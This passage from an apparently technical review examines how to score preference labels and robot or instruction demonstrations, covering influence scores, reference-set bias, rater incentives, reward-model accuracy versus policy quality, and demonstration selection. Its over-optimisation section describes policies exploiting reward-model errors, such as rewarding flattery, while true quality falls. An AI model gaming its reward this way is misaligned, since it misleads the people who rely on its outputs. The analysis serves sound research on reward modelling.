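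The reference set also has to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues kept the Anthropic-HH training pairs but took 145 reference pairs from HelpSteer2, again with short chosen answers. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts, and a newer model wrote its answers. The AUC dropped to 0.62, below the roughly 0.70 one would expect from flagging every label where the longer answer was chosen. A developer therefore can't assume that a respected public dataset will work as a reference set for every collection of labels.

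Random errors in the reference set do comparatively little damage. Zhang and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of their reference labels and repeated the selection. With 40% flipped, Llama's average win rate over three benchmarks was 79.4%, compared with 86.0% for the clean reference set and 76.6% for training on all the data. For Qwen the figures were 66.0%, 68.7% and 62.5%. The noisy set still helped Llama somewhat, since selecting its pairs by reward gap alone, without a reference set, gave 77.0%.

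The errors did little damage because they largely cancel out. While a model still predicts close to even odds for most pairs, a flipped reference label produces a gradient about as large as a correct label would, in the opposite direction. With 40% flipped, the average reference gradient keeps its direction and loses four-fifths of its size (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). A ranking by influence depends only on the direction, and 12,000 pairs are enough to average out most of the remaining noise. A shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, doesn't cancel out however large the set is.

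Noise can still change the size of the scores, which matters if they determine payments. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise to the inputs of the reference examples but left the training data unchanged. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts an item's label from the most similar training examples. The Shapley values shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive. This is partly because Shapley values add up to the total gain in measured performance, which noise lowers. A supplier would therefore earn less because the buyer's test data had deteriorated. The paper concludes that Shapley values are "not purely intrinsic properties of training data".

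Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values and shifts them until the right share is positive. It works well in their tests on six real datasets, but it takes its targets from the clean version of the reference set. A buyer who has only a noisy set doesn't know those targets.

### The circularity argument

A label's score measures its effect on agreement with the reference labels. If the reference labels are biased, training labels with the same bias get high scores, and the developer can't detect the problem from the scores. Scoring the reference labels by their own effect would require a second reference set, so the developer eventually has to trust some labels for their fidelity. On this argument, the utility view explains how to extend trust from a few labels to many, but not why the first few deserve it.

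This circularity doesn't arise when performance can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion, such as by checking whether a program passes its tests, but preference labels matter least for such tasks.

Someone who defines a label's quality by its effect can accept all this and reply that a few trustworthy labels are affordable. A developer who needs 50,000 training labels can't have an expert check each one, but can pay experts for several hundred and use those to assess the rest. Min and colleagues defend their method in much this way, as a substitute for large-scale expert labelling.

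The evidence for this reply is fairly good. In Min and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stopped improving after about 50 reference pairs for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy. Driss and colleagues found that 250 good labels were more useful as a reference set than as extra training data. Zhang and colleagues' reference labels came from the same dataset as the training labels, so they were no better, but they still improved the selection. Reference labels apparently don't need to be individually reliable as long as their errors are random.

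All of these tests, however, used the reference set to find labels that pull the model in a broadly wrong direction. A length bias affects many labels in the same way, so 50 pairs can expose it. Measuring how a population divides takes far more data. If people split 70 to 30 in favour of answer A, the share for A in a sample of 50 labels has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so it could easily be 60% or 80%. If the reward model correctly predicts 70%, the labels for B will look harmful when the reference share is 80% and helpful when it is 60%. Estimating the share to within three points takes about 900 labels for just one kind of pair.

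The reply also depends on the experts agreeing with each other. In MultiPref, the two experts on a pair disagreed about half the time, so different experts would endorse different labels. Min and colleagues' simulation has a single expert, Alice, whose preferences are correct by definition. It shows that influence scores can be used to pass an expert's priorities on to another labeller, but it can't show whether those priorities are right.

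### A reference set for a divided population

How developers combine the votes in a reference set can matter as much as who casts them. In the population that splits 70 to 30, a reward model that has learned the split perfectly predicts a 70% chance of A. The reference gradient is then 0.70 minus the share of reference labels for A. A training label's gradient is −0.30 if the label is for A and +0.70 if it is for B. The label's influence score is the product of the two gradients, apart from the Hessian and the number of labels, which change the scale here but not the sign.

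| How the reference labels were made | Share for A | Score of a label for A | Score of a label for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | 100% | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| One accurately recorded vote per pair | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| The same votes with 10% flipped by mistake | 66% | −0.012 | +0.028 |

Majority voting makes every honest label for B look harmful, and the harm looks more than twice as large as the benefit of a label for A. A developer who removes the labels with the worst scores will therefore remove the minority's labels first. Random mistakes have the opposite effect. They pull the reference share towards an even split, which makes labels for A look slightly harmful. Neither result is evidence of how carefully the training labels were made.

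In each row, the scores of the 70 labels for A and the 30 labels for B add up to zero. Influence scores always do this when training has reached a minimum, because the label gradients then cancel. So whenever some labels have positive scores, others must have negative ones, even if every rater was careful and honest. This alone makes it a mistake to treat a negative score as evidence of a bad label.

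Every label in the second row helps a little, even though its influence score is zero. With 100 training labels, retraining without one label for B would raise the reference loss by 0.00012, and retraining without one label for A would raise it by 0.00002. A minority label therefore helps about five times as much as a majority one. The scores are zero because they measure only the slope of the reference loss, which is zero where the loss is lowest.

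Naggita and LaChance observed a related problem in ordinary classification. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91% of the runs succeeded and the rest crashed. Two kinds of Shapley value gave the crashed runs lower values than the successful ones, although predicting crashes requires examples of them. Across nine datasets, removing the lowest-valued 20% of the data usually made the classes less balanced. A version of the Shapley value that treats each class separately reduced this bias.

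The simplest protection for preference labels is to collect several votes on each reference pair and keep them all, instead of keeping only the majority choice. The reference loss is then lowest when the model predicts the actual split of votes, so minority labels no longer look like errors.

### Raters who learn what the reference set rewards

Scores can also change how people label if their pay depends on the scores. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) proposes paying each contributor in proportion to their data's influence on a test set that the buyer holds. It argues that honest work then maximises a contributor's expected pay. In its example, a dishonest contributor submits random noise to save effort. A preference rater could also report what most people would say instead of their own preference.

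Suppose the reference set preserves the 70–30 split, but the reward model has not yet learned anything about this kind of pair and predicts 50%. The reference gradient is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, so a label for A scores 0.10 and a label for B scores −0.10. Raters who click at random score zero on average. Raters who report their own preferences average 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.04, and raters who always guess the majority view score 0.10. Honest raters therefore score higher than careless ones, but raters who guess the majority view score more than twice as high as honest raters.

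When the model's prediction reaches 70%, every label earns zero, so the buyer no longer rewards any effort. With a majority-vote reference set, imitation is still rewarded. A rater who prefers B loses 0.21 by saying so and gains 0.09 by choosing A.

Other payment rules have the same difficulty with honest differences. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) describes a rule that penalises contributors according to the difference between the averages they report. It proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no contributor gains by lying when the others are honest. The rule makes sense when everyone is measuring the same quantity, but it would penalise two honest raters with different tastes because their averages would differ.

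Shen and colleagues warn that participants in a data market could manipulate the reference set. A buyer who wanted to pay a supplier less could choose a reference set on which the supplier's data helps little. A supplier who never sees the reference set would find this hard to detect.

Keeping the reference set secret doesn't stop raters from imitating it. In Min and colleagues' simulation, Bob moved much closer to Alice's priorities using only the influence scores of his own labels, without seeing her weights. This was the goal there, because Alice was the expert. But a paid rater who receives a score for every label could learn the priorities of any reference set, including a biased one. The rater's scores would rise while the labels became less informative about what anyone else prefers. A buyer can make this harder by reporting only an average score for each large batch. Alternatively,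 the buyer can remove the incentive by paying a flat rate and using the scores only to decide which labels a second person should check.

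## Whether higher reward accuracy gives a better policy

Nearly all the scores described so far measure a label's effect on a reward model, usually by the model's accuracy or loss on reference pairs. But the developer releases the policy, so these scores are useful only if a better reward model leads to a better policy.

Researchers use two settings to test whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, and the policy doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, often with the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the rewards change the policy's parameters over many rounds. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling much better than those of PPO.

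### Early evidence that accuracy is not enough

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of labels flipped at random. Each model in turn stood in for true human preferences, and the team used it to score policies trained on the other nine. They measured a policy's success as its gain in this "true" reward divided by the gain from training on that reward directly.

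The rank correlation between reward accuracy and this success was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still differ considerably. Accuracy on particular subjects also predicted PPO results poorly. A reward model's accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with the policy's success on mathematics prompts. The ten models differed only in how many random errors their labels contained, so accuracy probably predicted success better here than it would for reward models that differ in design or data, which can go wrong in more ways.

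Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train the best policies. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. By varying how long they trained the reward models, they obtained accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model whose accuracy was somewhere in the middle of the range.

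The evidence for this paradox is thin. Three other reward models scored the final answers, and their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best of the models under test. Chen and colleagues also looked for the highest point among many combinations of accuracy and training time, and noise alone could easily put that point in the middle. They suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting. But they also report that, on relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, and this difference may matter more.

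### How far apart the rewards are

Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write answers with above-average rewards and less likely to write the others. If the reward model gives nearly the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks those answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the rewards differ by the reward variance, which is calculated over answers sampled from the current policy.

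Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.99 and 1. Both rank every pair identically, so their accuracy is the same. The average rewards are 0.015 and 0.500, and the variances are

0.495 × 0.015² + 0.495 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.985² ≈ 0.0098

0.495 × 0.500² + 0.495 × 0.490² + 0.01 × 0.500² ≈ 0.245

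which differ about 25-fold. In the simplest kind of policy, where each answer has its own adjustable score, training pushes that score up or down by

probability × (reward − average reward)

Under the low-variance model, the largest push is 0.0099, on C. Under the high-variance model, the pushes are 0.24 on B and −0.25 on A. The policy's average reward, as each model measures it, initially rises about 760 times as fast under the high-variance model.

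Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Reducing the variance 25-fold raises the minimum training time only about threefold, but actual training can take much longer than that. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own reward. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, and a reward model that suits one policy may give nearly the same reward to all of another policy's likely answers.

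A wide spread of rewards helps only if it separates responses that people value differently. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0.01 and 1, so people think B is hardly better than A. Training with the high-variance model quickly makes the policy favor B. By the time B's probability reaches 95%, C's has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%, and the true average reward is slightly lower than at the start. Training with the low-variance model is slow, but it moves the policy towards C.

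*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of trap can occur even when the rewards are exactly right. In its example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training on the true rewards concentrates it on the mediocre answer, where it can stay arbitrarily long. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 helps because it removes the trap.

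To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, using an existing reward model in place of true preferences. They made a sixth by keeping the true ranking but shrinking the gaps between rewards. It had 100% accuracy but a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. After one pass of reinforcement learning with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

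The experiment used only six reward models, and the sixth was built to separate accuracy from variance. The other five rank the same by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. Still, training on the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several policies. The one with the highest variance for every policy was also inaccurate, and its large gains in its own reward didn't carry over to the true reward.

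The spread in rewards has to be among the policy's own answers, not the dataset's. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, compared several preference datasets and found the widest average gap between chosen and rejected answers in HelpSteer3. But the reward model scored answers to HelpSteer3's more complex prompts inconsistently during reinforcement learning, and the released model was trained on Anthropic-HH prompts.

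When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the effect of a training step also depends on how often the policy is right. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives the effect of one step on a prompt and finds it proportional to √(α(1 − α)), where α is the share of the policy's answers that are right. This factor is 0.5 when half are right, about 0.1 when 99% are, and zero when all or none are.

### Newer tests of reward models

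Accuracy predicts how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same policy on seven tasks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This is largely to be expected, since the benchmark also tests choosing the best of several answers.

They then used 17 of the reward models for PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

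| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

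The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Training with a model that scored 49.8 improved the policy by 6.1 points. Among the nine matched models, higher benchmark scores didn't go with better policies (the correlation is about −0.25). Very poor reward models did train poor policies, so accuracy matters up to a point, which in this experiment was a benchmark score somewhere between 42 and 50.

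Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answer's reward is below the average for the policy's own answers, because training would make that answer less likely anyway. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The new measure also requires sampling from each policy, although this takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

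In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got steadily higher rewards as its performance on outside tests collapsed. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. An unsound reason might be that a sympathetic answer is better because it has bullet points.

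Lai and colleagues count a reward model's verdict as correct only if both its choice and its reasons match a reference. Across their reward models, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's later performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of that difference seems to come from one model, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking the reasons probably helps, mainly by identifying the occasional reward model that ruins a policy.

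### Over-optimisation

The collapse under RRM-32B is an example of over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Reward accuracy may not reflect these errors at all, because the answers that exploit them may be very rare before training.

Suppose a policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it one point too high, which puts it one point above the policy's usual answers. A reference set of 3,000 pairs of the policy's answers would more likely than not contain no such answer, in which case the error wouldn't affect measured accuracy. The ideal policy under the usual penalty multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(reward gap / β). If β is 0.1, the one-point gap multiplies the odds of the bad answer by about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the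 ideal policy's output.

In best-of-16 sampling, by contrast, the bad answer would be among the candidates for only 0.16% of prompts. This is probably one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better.

The example is compatible with Shang and colleagues' theorem that errors on very unlikely answers hardly affect training, because the theorem covers a fixed training time. The probability below which an answer counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially as that time increases. A developer who stops early may therefore never see the bad answer, but one who trains until the policy approaches its ideal solution will.

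Wen and colleagues calculate the mildest case of over-optimisation, in which the reward is the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise. The real share of any apparent gain is then

true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and harder selection raises the true reward by half as much as it raises the reward model's score. The experiments matched this pattern for some pairs of reward models. For others with similar accuracy, the true reward fell as selection became harder, which independent noise of this kind can't explain.

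Reward models can also do well at best-of-n selection and then fail under PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models were about equally good at choosing among answers, but PPO training with two of them soon made the policy worse.

### What this means for a single label

A label can raise reward accuracy without changing the policy. It might reverse the order of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.01, or correct the order of two answers that the policy never gives. It might also correct the order of two answers that score below the policy's average and that training was already making less likely. In the range where Malik and colleagues' nine matched reward models all produced about equally good policies, even thousands of labels that improved the benchmark score might have made the policy no better.

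Labels can also change the policy without changing the reward model's accuracy. In the example with answers A, B and C, labels that raised B's reward from 0.01 to 0.99 wouldn't change any ranking, so they wouldn't affect accuracy, but they would completely change what the policy learned. A label that taught the reward model to reject the one-in-10,000 answer also wouldn't affect accuracy if no reference pair contained that answer, even though without the label the policy could learn to give that answer most of the time.

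Influence scores based on the reference loss avoid part of this problem because the loss depends on the size of the reward gaps. But the loss doesn't measure errors on answers missing from the reference set.

A preference label also leaves out the rater's reasons. Someone who prefers an answer for its sympathy and someone who prefers it for its bullet points submit the same label, and the reward model may learn to reward either quality. Raters could write down their reasons, as HelpSteer3's raters did, but this takes longer. Lai and colleagues had a language model write most of the reasons for their training data.

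### Scoring labels by their effect on the policy

The simplest remedy is to keep scoring labels by their effect on the reward model, but to draw the reference pairs from the policy's own answers. The evidence that this helps is mixed. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from the policy they were training, its correlation with success under PPO was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for answers from many models, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n sampling, using the policy's own answers lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64.

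Razin and colleagues, however, found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's answers but low accuracy on the policy's were poor at training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation. The two results may differ because Wen and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same pairs of answers, with errors scattered at random. Razin and colleagues trained different models on different answers, so some were trained on very few answers like the policy's. A developer who buys labels on other models' answers is closer to the situation Razin and colleagues studied.

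This remedy requires people to label new reference pairs as the policy changes. If 250 pairs are enough, replacing them ten times takes 2,500 labels, which is few compared with a training set of 50,000. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers won't show up in any plausible number of randomly sampled pairs. The developer would have to look for such faults deliberately, for example by labelling the highest-scoring answers from a policy that has trained for too long.

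Another remedy is to score labels through DPO. Each label's gradient is then taken with respect to the policy's own parameters, so there is no separate step from reward model to policy to account for. Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs that improved their policies this way, and Tamine and colleagues also valued their nine sources through DPO-like training. Scoring takes about as much compute as it would for a reward model of the same size.

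However, DPO scores measure the loss on fixed pairs of reference answers that the policy didn't write, and lowering that loss doesn't necessarily improve the policy's own answers. The scores also describe a label's effect under DPO, so a developer who trains with PPO can't assume that the same labels will help. PPO uses the reward model to score new answers throughout training, while DPO doesn't.

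*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tries to trace specific changes in behaviour back to labels. After training on Anthropic-HH, four language models became better at recognising immoral actions but more likely to leak private information a user had asked them to protect. To find the labels responsible, the researchers built reference pairs from each model's answers before and after a training stage. For DPO, they calculated each label's influence on the policy. They couldn't do this directly for PPO, so they measured each label's influence on how the reward model ranked the earlier and later answers.

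This takes no more compute than ordinary influence scores, and the reference pairs contain the behaviour that the developer wants to explain. The substitute for PPO assumes that the policy changed because of how the reward model ranks the two answers, and it leaves out everything that happened during training. The scores mostly matched the researchers' expectations for labels they picked out because they seemed likely to do harm. The researchers didn't remove those labels and retrain, so it is unknown whether the scores predict a change in the policy.

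The most complete remedy would follow a label's effect through reinforcement learning. A label changes the reward model, which changes the reward for every answer and therefore the next policy update. The updated policy produces different answers, which become the data for later updates. *RL-IF* (2026) covers the later part of this process by tracking how a change to one training sample affects future updates and data collection. Earlier methods measured only the effect on a nearby update.

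Most work of this kind scores the policy's answers during training rather than the labels used to train the reward model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to be less toxic and dropped training records with negative influence, which made up roughly half the total. This halved the time each round spent on updates, and the model surpassed ordinary training in less than half as many rounds. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores answers by gradient similarity, which becomes less accurate when the reference set is noisy.

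These methods make training more efficient, but they take the reward model as given. If the reward model overrates flattery, a score based on its rewards will mark flattering answers as helpful. None of these studies extends the calculation back to preference labels, which would require differentiating through the training of both the reward model and the policy.

A developer can extend the retraining test to the policy by removing a group of labels and retraining both the reward model and the policy. The scores of the nine policies from Malik and colleagues' matched reward models had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If that is typical of the variation between runs, detecting an improvement of 0.1 points would take about 240 full training runs with the labels and 240 without them. Detecting a difference of one point would take two or three runs of each kind, so the test is practical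 for choosing between two suppliers but not for scoring individual labels.

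## Whether demonstrations can be scored the same way

A demonstration trains the policy directly, so a developer doesn't have to guess how a change in a reward model will carry over to behaviour. Training on demonstrations minimises the imitation loss, which is

−log(the policy's probability of the demonstrator's action)

averaged over every step. For a language model, each word is an action. A demonstration has no rejected answer, so reward accuracy isn't defined for it. The developer has to measure its effect by the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations or by the policy's success at the task.

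InstructGPT's answers kept improving long after its held-out loss had stopped improving, so these two measures can disagree. Robots allow a cleaner test because anyone can see whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a ball in a basket.

### Why a lower imitation loss may not mean a better policy

Held-out loss tests a policy only in situations the demonstrator reached, but a policy acting alone has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A policy that errs on 0.5% of steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one that errs on 1% succeeds 13% of the time. The half-point difference in error rate could easily go unnoticed in an average over all steps.

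A skilled but unusual demonstration can also raise the loss. Suppose nine in ten held-out demonstrations reach for a cup from the left and the rest from the right, and both approaches work. If extra right-hand demonstrations lower the policy's chance of going left from 90% to 80%, the loss on that choice rises from 0.33 to 0.36, but the policy succeeds as often as before.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket. Cowling measured how far the actions of 82 trained policies were from those in 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared this error with the results of 930 trials on the robot. For each kind of policy, lower error was associated with more success, but no more strongly than one would expect from the number of training demonstrations alone. Among policies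 trained on the same demonstrations, error didn't predict success at all. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, although Cowling measured its error over a shorter period than the others', which made its error look smaller.

In 96% of that policy's trials, the arm never moved. Demonstrators had paused before starting, so holding still was the correct action in the opening frames of both the training and held-out demonstrations. Cutting the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while held-out error got slightly worse (on a different set of frames). A score based on held-out loss could therefore have favoured the demonstrations with the longest pauses. Held-out error was more useful once the arm was moving. For SmolVLA, a pretrained policy that often failed to start, held-out error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success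 among the trials in which the arm moved.

Cowling studied one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrators had worked in, but held-out loss has been a poor guide to success on other robots too. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), which compared 21 policies, each policy's lowest held-out loss had almost no correlation (0.08) with how often it inserted a connector. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot trained on 100 demonstrations never succeeded at the point in training when its held-out loss was lowest. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%.

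These studies compare whole policies, not the effects of single demonstrations. But a leave-one-out effect is the difference between two policies trained on nearly identical data, and Cowling found held-out error least informative for such comparisons. However, ten trials per policy were probably too few to reveal small differences in success.

### Tracing success back to demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, replaced the reference loss in the influence formula with the policy's expected success. Nobody has a formula for how a box slides or a rope bends, so they couldn't differentiate success directly. They used an identity from reinforcement learning, which needs only the actions that the policy took and the outcome of each trial. A demonstration's score is then

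the average over trials of R × A

where R is +1 for a successful trial and −1 for a failed one, and A is the demonstration's total influence on the log-probabilities of the actions in that trial.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 25 trials, and a demonstration has an influence of 2 on each success and 3 on each failure. Its score is (10 × 2 − 15 × 3) / 25 = −1. The demonstrator completed the task, but the demonstration counts as harmful because it mainly supports the actions that lead the policy to fail.

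This calculation needs only trials whose outcomes anyone can check, not reference demonstrations. But it relies on approximations, because the policies generate actions by removing noise in many steps, which makes the probability of an action hard to compute. The obvious substitute, the training loss, worked poorly, so Agia and colleagues used the squared size of the network's output instead.

Tests of CUPID's scores on a real robot arm used 25 trials for scoring and 25 for evaluation. In one task, the robot slid a box under a shelf in 80 demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it first in 40 others. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy slid the box every time and always failed. Policies retrained on demonstrations chosen by CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, about as often as policies retrained on data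 chosen by someone who knew the problem. In another task, the policy had learned to associate a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, even when another book lay on top. Filtering the demonstrations with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

The size of the benefit depends on the task. In simulation, a policy needed only about 15% of the demonstrations to learn to lift a cube, but removing almost any demonstration hurt a policy that placed a nut on a peg. A difficult two-armed task benefited most. A much larger pretrained policy, π0, also improved when Agia and colleagues retrained it on demonstrations selected for the small policy. Some demonstrations, such as those that slide the unbalanced box, are apparently bad for any policy.

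### Larger policies and complementary demonstrations

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to policies with billions of parameters. It cut the scoring time for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26 by compressing the gradients and simplifying the Hessian. A single ranking would favour tasks with large gradients, so *ATHENA* combined each demonstration's rank on its own task with its rank on the other tasks.

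On six real tasks with 25 trials each, a policy trained on the best two-thirds of 720 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. Training on a random two-thirds gave 50.0%, and training on all of them gave 60.0%. The lead over random selection is too large to be chance variation in the trials, but the lead over the full dataset could be chance. In simulation, training on half the demonstrations gave an average success rate of 30.3%, compared with 29.4% for all of them.

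*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses redundancy among demonstrations. Two demonstrations with equal CUPID scores may support the same successful trials or different ones, and in the second case a developer would want both. TUCO records each demonstration's influence on every trial separately, which resembles keeping a separate Shapley value for each reference example. It starts with demonstrations that support success and gives extra credit to those whose patterns of influence differ from those of the demonstrations already chosen.

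Zhu and colleagues trained policies on ten real demonstrations plus simulated ones, and ran 40 real trials per task. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Simulated demonstrations added | Insert a peg | Stack cubes | Place a cupcake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| All 1,200 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Random 600 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
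| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

Using 600 demonstrations chosen with TUCO instead of all 1,200 raised the average success rate by 60 points, while using 600 chosen at random left it unchanged. TUCO's lead over CUPID is less certain because it averaged only 2.1 points in simulation.

The real-robot scores, however, used only ten successful trials and no failures. Because R was always +1, a high score means that a demonstration makes those ten recordings more probable, which is close to its effect on a held-out imitation loss. The experiment therefore shows that influence can find useful demonstrations, but it does not show that measuring success works better than measuring loss.

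Scores based explicitly on loss have a mixed record. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) defines a demonstration's quality as its contribution to lowering the loss on validation demonstrations, and reports consistent improvements over earlier selection methods. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in five simulated settings. It beat random selection in two and did slightly worse in three. For each influence-type method they tested, two runs with different random seeds shared only about 26 to 32 of the 45 demonstrations selected for a task. They didn't test CUPID.

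Their own method, PICKER, needs no gradients or trials. It scores a demonstration higher if the pretrained policy represents its situations much like those in the target task and makes errors in the same direction on both. PICKER beat random selection in all five settings, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Loss-based scores can therefore work, since PICKER too is derived from how a training step affects the loss. In a separate test, its advantage nearly vanished when it selected 450 demonstrations per task instead of 50.

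### Scores that ignore performance

A developer could instead look for good demonstrations without measuring any policy. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations by their contribution to

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where S is the situation, A the action and H the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score is high when actions vary across the dataset but are predictable from the situation. If an object is equally often on the left and right, a demonstrator who always reaches towards it provides one bit of mutual information. One who always reaches left, or reaches at random, provides none.

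The DemInf method compresses situations and actions into a few numbers each, estimates the mutual information between the two from the distances between neighbouring data points, and averages it over each demonstration. Its rankings agreed well with experts' quality ratings, and on one real task it perfectly separated the good demonstrations from the deliberately clumsy ones. Filtering with DemInf also improved simulated policies, by more than 10% on one task.

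Predictable actions aren't always useful. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that DemInf may favour a robot that pauses for a long time, and Cowling's results show how much harm pauses can do. In the box task, DemInf rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as worse because they varied more, so the retrained policy kept sliding the box. DemInf had no information about the change to the box, whereas CUPID had data from 25 failed trials.

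Expert review has a similar limitation. In Agia and colleagues' simulations, DemInf kept demonstrations with higher human ratings than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. Removing the lowest-rated demonstrations made policies worse on two of three tasks. On Xu and colleagues' real robot, selecting demonstrations by expert-defined quality led to a 47.3% success rate, slightly lower than selecting them at random. All 720 demonstrations were already high quality, so an expert had little to remove. Ratings were more useful where some demonstrators had made obvious errors, as in a rope-tying task that Agia and colleagues designed with four levels of quality.

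Which demonstrations are best also depends on the policy. On the nut-and-peg task, Hejna and colleagues improved a simple image-based policy by filtering the demonstrations, while Agia and colleagues found that nearly every demonstration helped a diffusion policy that received exact object positions. A more capable policy may be able to learn from clumsy demonstrations that would make a simpler policy worse.

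### Choosing instruction data for language models

For a language model, a demonstration is usually an instruction paired with a good response. *LESS* (2024) popularised choosing such data by comparing each candidate's gradient with the gradients of a few examples of the target task. Training on the top 5% beat training on a random 5% by two to five points, and often beat training on the full dataset.

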